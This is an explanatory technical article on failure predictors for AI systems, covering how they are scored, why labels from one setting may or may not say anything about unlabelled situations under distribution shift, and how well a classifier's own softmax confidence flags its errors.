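# Can a failure predictor generalize to situations nobody has given feedback on?

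## What is a failure predictor, and when is it extrapolating?

A failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely another system is to go wrong in a given situation. It learns from feedback, which consists of labels from people or automatic tests that record whether the system's behaviour was acceptable. Engineers use failure predictors to decide when a robot should stop, when a language model should decline to answer and when a human should take over. Because labels cover only a small part of the situations a system encounters in use, much of a predictor's value depends on how well it performs in the unlabelled ones.

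*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent keeps driving when it should pull over for an approaching ambulance. Its representation of the road has no feature for emergency vehicles, so the scenes with and without the ambulance are identical to it, and more practice in the same simulator would not help. A second model may still predict the error. The agent does register the size and colour of vehicles, and if its labelled mistakes cluster around certain sizes and colours, the second model can warn of an error when similar vehicles appear.

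The agent can be any system that acts or answers, such as a driving policy, an image classifier or a language model. It takes an action in situation *x*, and the feedback label *y* is 1 if that action was unacceptable and 0 if it was acceptable. The failure predictor maps *x* to a score *s(x)*, which is higher where failure is more likely. When *s(x)* exceeds an alarm threshold *t*, the agent stops, abstains or asks for help. *SAFE* (2025) uses the same parts to detect failures in robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) has a single label, but the detector produces a new score at every step and compares it with a threshold that also changes from step to step.

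Researchers use "prediction" loosely. Sentinel, a robot monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), detects failures as they occur rather than forecasting them. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long research tasks, distinguishes detecting failure at completion from predicting it earlier, and finds that early uncertainty predicts the outcome poorly. These agents often abandon one line of search for another, which weakens the link between confidence midway and success at the end. A score that becomes informative only at the last step can still be used to withhold a bad answer from the user, but it comes too late to stop the run early.

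### Failure, novelty and failure rates

A failure predictor estimates whether an agent will fail on a particular case. This differs from a novelty detector, which estimates whether a case is unlike the training data and uses no information about whether the agent fails on it. It also differs from an estimate of the overall failure rate, which can be exactly right for a set of cases without indicating which of them will go wrong.

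Novelty is often used to predict failure, because neural networks usually do well on data like their training data and worse elsewhere. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that novelty and failure are only loosely related. The paper's image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test photographs. It was still right on 80.4% when their brightness was doubled, so an alarm on every brightened image would have been false about four times in five. The classifier also failed on some of the most familiar inputs possible, misclassifying 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

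Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every novel image and accepts every familiar one. The detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar images, even when the novel images belonged to classes the network had never learned and so could not classify correctly. It missed a larger share when the novel images were instead blurred, brightened or maliciously altered. The exact share depends on how many novel images the test contains, but any detector of this kind will miss some errors on familiar inputs.

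Abstaining on every unfamiliar input, however, makes a model less useful. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a reading-comprehension model on questions about Wikipedia passages. It answered 81% of questions correctly on that dataset and between 40% and 48% on four of five unfamiliar ones. Abstaining on all the unfamiliar datasets would lose those correct answers. *SAFE* calls the assumption that any unseen scenario is a failure "overly restrictive" for general-purpose robots, which constantly meet new tasks.

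A large advantage of novelty detection is that it needs no examples of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) builds a monitor from a few successful rollouts alone, combining a novelty score with a second signal, but notes that recent robot policies often cope with brief or mild novelty. Where nobody has recorded any failures, a method like this may be the only option.

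The labels also differ. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the "failure label" from the "outlier label". Only the failure label depends on the classifier's answer, so replacing the classifier with a better one changes the failure labels but not the outlier labels.

### Four distances from the labelled situations

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a predictor was trained on and those it meets in use. In a covariate shift, the mix of situations changes but the correct answer for each one does not. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A blurred photo of an ape is a covariate shift, and so is a photo of an ape breed missing from the training data, because "ape" is still the right answer. A photo of a meerkat is a different kind of shift, because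 neither available answer is right.

A predictor extrapolates when someone uses it outside the range of its labelled situations. Geometry gives a poor definition of that range. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, for data with as many dimensions as images, new examples almost never fall inside the region that mixtures of the training examples fill. By that standard nearly every use is extrapolation. It is more informative to ask what has changed, and four kinds of change lie at roughly increasing distances from the labels:

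- An unvisited state of the same task. The labels cover some positions in a game and the agent reaches others.
- A new task of the same kind. The labels cover seven manipulation tasks for a robot arm, which now attempts an eighth.
- A new domain. The labels come from questions about Wikipedia passages, and users ask about news articles.
- A kind of failure nobody has labelled. Every label concerns drifting out of lane, and the agent fails to give way to an ambulance.

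Success at one distance is weak evidence of success at the next. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which an agent's safe behaviour extends to new trajectories of its training tasks but not to new tasks. It studies the agent's own behaviour rather than a predictor's scores, but the gap between unvisited states and new tasks is the same. The ordering of distances is also approximate, because an unlabelled kind of failure can occur in the most familiar task. Sentinel, for example, checks for erratic movement and lack of progress, and its developers acknowledge that these two categories may not cover every failure.

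Studies use "unseen" for several of these distances. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use it for states of the same game on which an expert gave no feedback. Kamath and colleagues use it for a dataset that the developer has no access to. *SAFE* uses it for tasks withheld from the detector, such as three of the ten in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-10. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such held-out tasks come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and tests instead on rollouts with changes such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions.

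A situation can also be new to the predictor but familiar to the agent. The robot models in the LIBERO experiments had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so the "unseen" tasks were new only to the failure detector. Agents fail far more often on tasks that are new to them. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks a robot model has trained on and 30–60% on others. Good results on familiar tasks therefore don't show how well the detector would work on the larger and possibly different set of failures that occur on new ones.

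### How a predictor is scored

Suppose a predictor gives a failure score to each of ten situations before an agent meets them, and the agent fails in four. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show what happens if the agent acts on that row's case and every case below it, and abstains on the rest.

| Case | Failure score | Outcome | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | failure | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |
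| B | 0.80 | failure | 90% | 3/9 = 33% |
| C | 0.60 | success | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| D | 0.50 | failure | 70% | 2/7 = 29% |
| E | 0.35 | success | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| F | 0.30 | success | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| G | 0.25 | failure | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| H | 0.15 | success | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| I | 0.10 | success | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| J | 0.05 | success | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |

The most common summary is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Failures A and B outrank all six successes, D outranks five and G outranks three, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

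Selective prediction means letting the agent abstain when its predicted chance of error is too high. Coverage is the share of cases on which it acts, and risk is the share of those that fail. With a threshold of 0.40, the agent acts on cases E to J, so coverage is 60% and risk falls from 40% to 17%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, here the average of the last column, is 0.19. Even a perfect ranking of the same ten cases would only reduce the area to 0.11, because the agent fails on four of them.

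Jaeger and colleagues prefer this area to AUROC because it reflects the agent's accuracy as well as the predictor's ranking. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that the area puts too much weight on failures that look safe. In the example, case G alone accounts for 58% of the area. Their alternative divides the undetected failures by all cases instead of only those the agent acted on, which reduces G's share to half.

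AUROC and the risk–coverage curve depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration instead concerns whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.30 end in failure. The scores in the table pass the weakest check of calibration, which compares the average score with the actual failure rate, because both are 40%. Dividing every score by ten would keep the order and the AUROC of 0.83, but the average predicted risk would fall to 4% and a threshold of 0.40 would never raise an alarm. Moving every score halfway towards 1 would also keep the order, but the lowest score would become 0.525 and the same threshold would stop the agent in all ten cases. A predictor that gave every case a score of 0.40 would match the failure rate exactly but have an AUROC of 0.5.

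*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart-disease risk that had almost equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, in a study of two million British patients. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be selected for treatment using the well-calibrated model. Using the other model, which ranks patients slightly better but overestimates risk, 206 would be selected.

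Thresholds are especially unreliable when a predictor is applied to new data. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) tests a model that scores candidate biomedical terms for human curators, each time on a dataset left out of training. The model ranked terms better than a simple count of votes, raising AUROC from 0.791 to about 0.85, but thresholds meant to give 95% precision gave only 90% to 91%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a more severe problem with conformal thresholds, which are set from past scores and carry a stated error rate. When a threshold set on one multiple-choice test was applied to another, a Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% using a threshold set on the second test. Two other models, Qwen and Gemma, answered none with the transferred threshold. Ranking and calibration also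 do not worsen together. When *Shared Doubt* (2026) moved a predictor of correct answers between languages, ranking worsened fairly steadily with linguistic distance, while calibration held up in some settings and collapsed in others.

Dividing every score by ten leaves the ranking intact because it treats all cases alike, but calibration errors that differ between groups of cases do damage the ranking. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, a model confidence of 0.6 meant about an 80% chance of a correct answer on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones, so a single threshold for both kinds let through too many errors on unfamiliar questions. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs an extreme case, in which a score ranks cases perfectly within each group but ranks cases from different groups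 almost entirely by which group they belong to. If half the cases in each group are failures and group *g* has share *q_g* of all cases, the overall AUROC is ½ + ½Σ*q_g*². With ten equal groups it is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Pooling tasks can also make a predictor look better than it is. A monitor that only detects which tasks are hard will get a good AUROC on a mixture of hard and easy tasks, even if it cannot distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

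## Why can feedback in one place say anything about another?

Labels from one set of situations put no limit on how often an agent fails in another, unless something connects the two. Suppose a delivery robot has worked in a warehouse, region A, where staff labelled each rollout as a success or a failure. It will next work in a hospital, region B. Its developers have unlimited video of the hospital, recorded before the robot arrives, but no labels. The same warehouse labels and hospital video are compatible with World 1, in which the robot will succeed at every hospital task, and World 2, in which it will fail at every one.

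A failure predictor built from these data gives the same scores in both worlds. If it predicts failure in a share *p* of hospital cases, its error rate on those cases is *p* in World 1 and 1 − *p* in World 2. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Neither random guessing nor more video changes the sum. Rankings have the same problem. If the robot fails in some hospital cases in one world and in exactly the other cases in a mirror world, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.8 in one has an AUROC of 0.2 in the other, because the failures and successes are swapped.

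Extrapolation often works in practice, but it always rests on an assumption as well as on data, even when a method has a good record on past shifts. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out that relying on such a record means assuming that whatever made the method work will hold next time. They call the question of when to trust such a record a centuries-old philosophical problem, and cite David Hume.

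### When labelled data determine accuracy elsewhere

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, formalize the argument for classifiers. Labelled data from the original setting, A, give the joint distribution *p_A(x, c)* of inputs *x* and correct answers *c*. Unlabelled data from the new setting, B, give the distribution of inputs there, *p_B(x)*. Proposition 1 states that, with no restriction on the classifier, these distributions and any assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the classifier's accuracy in B if and only if they uniquely determine *p_B(c | x)*, the relation between inputs and correct answers in B.

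One direction of the proof is simple, because anyone who knows *p_B(c | x)* can calculate how often the classifier is wrong. For the other direction, suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1 and two different relations fit everything known. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first relation makes 1 more likely than the second does, and answers 1 wherever the first makes 1 less likely. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first relation, and the data do not determine which relation is true. Corollary 1 follows from this. Without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy, including the one the paper proposes, works for every kind of shift.

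Predicting individual failures is at least as hard as estimating the failure rate, because the rate is the average of the chances of failure in each case. If the data don't determine the rate, they can't determine the individual chances either.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two bell curves. To put numbers on their example, suppose each input is a single measurement. Cases whose correct answer is 0 have measurements around −1, cases whose answer is 1 have measurements around +1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The labelled data contain equal numbers of each. In the new setting, the unlabelled measurements look like the same two curves mixed 90 to 10. Two explanations fit:

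- Under label shift, the mix of answers has changed, but each answer still produces the same measurements as before. In that case 10% of the new cases have the answer 1.
- Under covariate shift, the mix of measurements has changed, but each measurement has the same chance of going with the answer 1 as before. In that case about 28% of the new cases have the answer 1.

A classifier that always answers 0 is therefore either 90% or about 72% accurate, and no amount of further unlabelled data would show which.

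Covariate shift and label shift imply the same error rate for some classifiers. Garg and colleagues write that the two explanations give different error rates for every classifier, but a sign error in their derivation hides some exceptions. For example, a classifier that answers 1 for measurements above zero and 0 for those below is wrong about 16% of the time under both. The risk in individual cases is still unknown, because for a measurement just above zero, this classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong under covariate shift and a 90% chance under label shift.

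### Similar inputs are not enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study a learner that receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another, and must label new examples from the second. If the labels record an agent's failures, the learner is building a failure predictor. They consider three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and a single rule, among those the learner considers, that has low error on both distributions.

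Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared low-error rule are together enough for learning. The two impossibility theorems show that neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift. When either condition is missing, for any learner and any number of examples, some labelling of the new setting gives the learner an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

One of the paper's examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The labelled points are at the odd positions and all have the label 0, while the new points are at the even positions and all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no position is in both sets, so no position has two different labels. The two sets of inputs are also very similar, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set. But a threshold rule fitted to the odd positions is wrong at almost every even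 one. Ben-David and colleagues note that realistic data resemble this example more than one might expect, because in a large domain the same input rarely appears in both samples.

These theorems cover the worst case, where the labelling is as unfavourable to the learner as possible. Real failures usually follow some regularity, and each of the next four assumptions describes one that would make labels from A informative about B.

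### The same rule, with overlapping data

Suppose the robot fails in 2% of open corridors and 20% of crowded ones, and 10% of its warehouse rollouts were in crowded corridors. Its overall failure rate in the warehouse was 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If 60% of hospital corridors are crowded and the two rates stay the same, its failure rate in the hospital is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. Developers can get this figure by reweighting the warehouse labels, counting each crowded rollout six times and each open one 0.44 times, without changing the predictor's scores for individual corridors.

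The calculation requires labelled rollouts of both kinds. If every warehouse corridor in those rollouts was open, no weighting can supply the failure rate for the other kind. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes the labelling rule learned from one setting as arbitrary wherever that setting has no inputs. The same holds for agents that learn from demonstrations. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) observe in *Learning When to Stop* that if an expert visits entirely different states in training and in use, even infinite labelled data cannot determine what the expert would do in the new states.

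Thin overlap also makes the estimate noisy. If only ten of 10,000 warehouse rollouts were in crowded corridors, each would count 600 times, and one more failure among the ten would raise the estimated hospital failure rate by six percentage points.

The labelling rule may also change, for example if hospital floors are more slippery and the camera does not register it. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with the same labelled data and unlabelled inputs. Reweighting reduces the learner's error from 100% to almost zero in the task where the labelling rule carries over, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the task where the new setting has the opposite labels.

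### A risk that changes slowly with distance

Overlap is unnecessary if similar situations have similar risks. Let *R(x)* be the chance of failure in situation *x*, and let *d(x, x′)* be some measure of the distance between two situations. The assumption, known as Lipschitz continuity, is that for some constant *L* and every pair of situations

|*R(x)* − *R(x′)*| ≤ *L* · *d(x, x′)*.

If a labelled situation has known risk *r* and a new situation is at distance *d* from it, their risks differ by at most *Ld*. The new risk is therefore between *r* − *Ld* and *r* + *Ld*.

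Suppose the robot's risk is 2% in a corridor with two people, and each extra person changes it by at most five percentage points. The risk is then at most 7% with three people and 22% with six. With 22 people the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. If the true limit *L* is 20 points per person, the risk with four people could be as high as 42%, rather than the 12% maximum that the developers calculated. With several labelled situations, each gives a bound and the lowest one applies.

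No better bound follows from the same information. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) relies on a theorem that any function satisfying the condition on part of a space can be extended to the whole space with the same *L*. So in some possible world, the risk rises as fast as the bound allows. The assumption still allows many possible worlds, but it limits how much the risk can differ between them. With three people in the corridor, the difference is at most seven points instead of 100.

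Developers have to estimate *r* from repeated attempts, because a single pass-or-fail label does not reveal it. The assumption also fits poorly when the outcome of each situation is certain. The risk is then always 0% or 100%, so a limit of five points per person would require any success and any failure to differ by at least 20 people. Engineers therefore often apply the assumption to a graded safety measure, such as a robot's distance from obstacles. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) analyses algorithms that start from settings known to be safe and cautiously try others. For example, a robot might have to clear obstacles by at least 10 cm and clear them by 30 cm at one setting. If each step on the dial reduces the clearance by at most 5 cm, every setting within four steps is safe.

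All of this depends on knowing *L*. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that *L* is usually unknown and that a worst-case value is typically too large to let the safe region grow. Labels from A can show that *L* is at least as large as the steepest change between two labelled situations, but the change in B could be steeper. The choice of distance also matters. An ambulance far down the road raises the risk sharply but changes only a few pixels of a camera image, so the pixel distance is small.

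The risk of a safety failure may change especially abruptly between tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* compares the best controller for a simple linear system with and without a requirement to withstand disturbances. Under certain technical conditions, the best controller can change arbitrarily faster from one task to the next with the requirement than without it. The theorem is about an agent's actions rather than its failure risk, but it suggests that a value of *L* estimated from ordinary performance could be too low for safety.

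### Failures with a shared cause

Two settings with no inputs in common may still share the features relevant to failure. Suppose the robot's gripper drops glossy objects. Every object in the hospital may be new to the robot, but if gloss causes the failures and the predictor measures gloss, the warehouse labels still apply. Garg and colleagues state the condition for classifiers in terms of a function *h(x)* that keeps all the information in *x* relevant to the correct answer. If the relation between *h(x)* and the answer stays the same, and every value of *h(x)* in the new setting also occurs in the labelled data, reweighting works on *h(x)* as it does on raw inputs. The driving agent that Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe depends on the same idea, with the size and colour of vehicles as the shared features.

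The labelled data may not show which feature is the cause. If every glossy object in the warehouse was also heavy, a predictor based on weight fits the labels as well as one based on gloss. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves a version of the two-worlds result for this case. In one world the first feature is the cause and the second is a shortcut, and in the other their roles are reversed, but the labelled data have the same distribution in both. Wherever the two features disagree, as they would for a light glossy object, the correct label in one world is wrong in the other, so any classifier's accuracies on those inputs in the two worlds add up to 1.

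Some predictors lack the causal feature. Developers often train a model to use features that look alike in both settings. This increases overlap, but it can discard the information that distinguishes failures from successes. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the resulting error as unobservable. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model's features match across the two settings and its error on the labelled data is low, but it fails in the new setting.

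### A rule from a known class

Suppose the robot stops in time at every tested speed up to 1.0 metre per second and fails to at every tested speed from 1.2 upwards, with no tests above 1.3. If a single cut-off separates success from failure, it lies between 1.0 and 1.2, so the robot will fail at 2.0 metres per second even though nobody has tested any speed close to that. The outcome at 1.1 remains open, although there are labelled speeds on both sides of it. The labels settle a new case when all the rules that fit them agree about it, however far it is from the tested speeds. Goel and colleagues use the set of policies that fit the data, called the version space, to decide when an agent should stop.

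The conclusion is wrong if the true rule lies outside the class. For example, an emergency brake that engages only above 1.5 metres per second would let the robot stop safely at 2.0. The class must also contain a single rule that works well in all the settings, rather than a different good rule for each. In the example of odd and even positions, one threshold labels all the odd points correctly and another labels all the even points correctly, but no single threshold does both.

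When the assumption is true, the error from extrapolating can be bounded. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the chance of a good outcome depends only on a weighted sum of a person's features. The error outside the labelled range is then at most the error in the estimated weights times the radius of the new region and a constant. The paper acknowledges that data collected before deployment cannot test the assumed form. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even when a small class of rules contains the true one, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the domain gets larger, though most of them can be unlabelled.

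Nobody knows a small class of rules that contains the true failure rule of a large neural network. Rosenfeld and Garg propose a weaker principle. If every "reasonably simple" rule that roughly fits the labelled data implies a low error in the new setting, they think it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complex. This is a judgement about plausibility, so the true rule could still be very complex.

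### What unlabelled data can test

Unlabelled data from B can show that inputs have changed, how far they are from the labelled situations and which feature values are new, but not whether the change has altered the agent's failures. Suppose developers design a test that uses the warehouse labels and the hospital video to warn them of World 2, in which the robot always fails. The data are the same in World 1, so if the test gives a warning 90% of the time in World 2, it does so equally often in World 1.

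Each of the four assumptions has a part that concerns inputs and a part that concerns labels:

| Assumption | What unlabelled data from B can show | What remains unknown without labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, overlapping data | Whether the inputs in B also occur in A | Whether the agent fails on them as often as before |
| Slowly changing risk | The distance *d* to the nearest labelled situation | Whether *L* is large enough for B |
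| Shared cause | Whether the feature values in B also occur in A | Whether those features still determine failure |
| Known class of rules | Whether all rules that fit the labels agree on B | Whether the true rule belongs to the class |

A standard error bound has the same division. As given in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), a predictor's error in the new setting is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the labelled distribution, a discrepancy between the two sets of inputs, and λ, the lowest combined error that any one rule in the class achieves across both settings. Developers can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, but they generally cannot estimate λ without labels from the new setting. For the odd and even positions, the error on the labelled data is zero and the discrepancy is close to zero, so only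 λ can account for the true error of close to 100% in the new setting.

Some assumptions about labels also constrain the inputs, so unlabelled data can refute them. In the example with two bell curves, label shift implies that the new measurements are a mixture of the two original curves. A third cluster around +8 would contradict label shift, but even a perfect fit would not confirm it, because covariate shift is consistent with the same measurements.

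The failure rate can also change when the inputs do not. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) describes the case in which inputs carry no information about outcomes, so the frequency of outcomes can change without affecting the inputs. A worn motor that the robot's camera cannot see would increase failures in this way.

A system that must be safe in every world consistent with the data will be needlessly cautious in some of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for classifiers that return a set of possible answers. If a method has no labels from the new setting and must be reliable in two worlds it can't tell apart, it must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them. Similarly, the robot would have to raise an alarm in every hospital corridor, and in World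 1 all of those alarms would be false. A single labelled rollout in the hospital would distinguish World 1 from World 2, but worlds that differ less take more labels to tell apart. In the paper's setting, halving the permitted error in a threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels required.

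## Does a model's own confidence still flag its errors on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier's own confidence is the simplest failure predictor, because the classifier computes it with every answer and it requires no record of past failures. Low confidence is treated as a sign of a likely error. On unfamiliar images, this signal is usually still better than chance, and few more elaborate methods consistently beat it. But confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones less well than it does on familiar images, and it overstates the chance of being right. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, though language models produce similar probabilities.

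The two-worlds problem applies even to methods that use no failure labels. Anyone who relies on confidence in a new setting assumes that the classifier still makes most of its errors on low-confidence inputs.

### Softmax probabilities and margins

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z_K* into probabilities that add up to 1:

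*p_i* = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_*j* exp(*z_j*).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. A margin score is the difference between the two largest logits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares two inputs in an example. In the adapted version below, the inputs are two photographs, and the classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and birds.

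| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Bird logit | Maximum softmax probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 57.6% | 1.0 |
| Photo 2 | 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 51.2% | 0.1 |

The answer is "cat" for both photos, and photo 1 looks safer by both scores. Dividing every logit by three doesn't change the answers, but the softmax probabilities become 41.1% and 42.8%, so photo 2 now looks safer by that score. The margins shrink to 0.33 and 0.03, so photo 1 still looks safer by margin. The margin depends only on the top two logits, while the softmax probability depends on all of them, and shrinking the logits gives the lower ones more weight.

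*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) shows that as the logits grow, ranking inputs by softmax confidence approaches ranking them by margin. The overall scale of the logits doesn't affect a classifier's accuracy, but it can make softmax confidence look better or worse at flagging errors.

### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, so the earlier ape-and-bear classifier gives a meerkat a high probability for one class whenever that class's logit is well above the other's.

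The size of the logits matters too. The last layer multiplies the network's internal features by fixed weights. Suppose an unfamiliar photo produces features in the same proportions as photo 1 but five times as large. If the layer adds no constants, the logits become 5, 0 and 0, and the maximum softmax probability rises from 57.6% to 98.7%. With features ten times as large, it reaches 99.99%. The probability rises whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Margins have the same weakness, with the margin in this example growing from 1 to 10.

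An input can also be unusual in ways that leave confidence unchanged. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) considers a network that describes each image with 768 features. Because confidence is a single number, small changes to the features of any given image affect it in only one direction and have almost no effect in the other 767 independent directions.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

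By 2022 several research fields had proposed scores to replace softmax confidence, but each field tested them on its own kind of data. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare them on the same task of detecting a classifier's errors. It uses six main image datasets and includes familiar test images as well as three kinds of shift:

- Corruptions. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensities.
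- Unseen varieties of known classes. Examples are tissue scans from another hospital and animals photographed at new locations.
- New classes. Some are related to the task, like the meerkat, and others are unrelated, like a house number shown to a classifier of animals.

The benchmark's main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. None of the tested methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range. The softmax scores were best or close to best on all familiar test sets and on every shift except new classes, with or without averaging over 50 passes in which random parts of the network were switched off.

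ConfidNet, one of the losing methods, resembles a trained failure predictor because it adds a second network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. Whether it beat plain softmax confidence depended on the dataset, even without a shift. On wildlife photographs, its average error rate was 14.3% at familiar locations and 14.4% at new ones, compared with 6.2% and 7.0% for softmax. On the tissue scans, ConfidNet did better than softmax, at 0.5% compared with 1.0% for familiar hospitals and 13.2% compared with 14.3% for a new one.

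New classes are an exception because any answer the model gives for them is wrong, so detecting novelty also detects failure. Scores designed to detect novelty did best on objects unrelated to the task, but their advantage mostly disappeared on related new classes. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, was one score that kept its advantage. It reduced a vision transformer's average error rate from 14.7% to 12.4% on digits held out of training, but raised it from 7.0% to 15.8% on unseen varieties of known classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs.

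Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can spoil the softmax ranking. Very high probabilities round to exactly 1, which ties cases that should rank differently. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. Some methods may therefore have appeared to beat softmax confidence only because it was computed with too little precision.

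Softmax confidence was the best available score, but it was still inadequate. For the benchmark's convolutional networks, its average error rate rose from 1.0% to 14.3% on tissue scans from another hospital, and from 0.6% to 9.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These increases reflect the classifiers' lower accuracy as well as any worsening in the ranking.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare the ordering of a classifier's answers by confidence with a perfect ordering, which puts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a share *a* of all answers is correct, the perfect ordering's accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*. The selective classification gap is this accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

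In the earlier table of ten cases, *a* is 60%. At 60% coverage, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is 83%, a gap of 17 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the two cases the agent avoids are both failures, so the actual accuracy and the perfect ordering's accuracy are both 75% and the gap is zero.

The paper attributes the gap to five sources:

- noise, where even the full input does not settle the right answer
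- a classifier too simple to find the best answers
- ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- chance variation in a finite test set
- a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift

According to a theorem, the gap is at most the sum of such terms, but the list is more useful for identifying causes than for calculating the gap. The paper's formula for the second term can be zero even for a very bad classifier. Suppose "yes" has a 30% chance of being right for every input, and the classifier always answers "yes". At 30% coverage the gap is 70 points, but the terms for noise, simplicity and ranking add up to only 30.

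The decomposition helps explain why recalibration achieves so little. Temperature scaling, the most common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one constant. This can change how cases rank by confidence, as the two photographs show, but only with three or more classes and particular combinations of logits. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.876 across four other datasets, both with and without temperature scaling.

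Softmax confidence also misses some of the available information about errors. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features, using labelled images that the classifier had not trained on. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, this network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew substantially during training, even when the confidence was temperature-scaled. The result supports learning from failure labels, but the test images were familiar, so it does not show whether the advantage persists on unfamiliar inputs.

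Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened under shift. As they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for cancer in tissue scans and the test scans come from a hospital absent from its training data. Under these shifts, the cases that remained after abstaining on low-confidence ones were no longer mainly easy.

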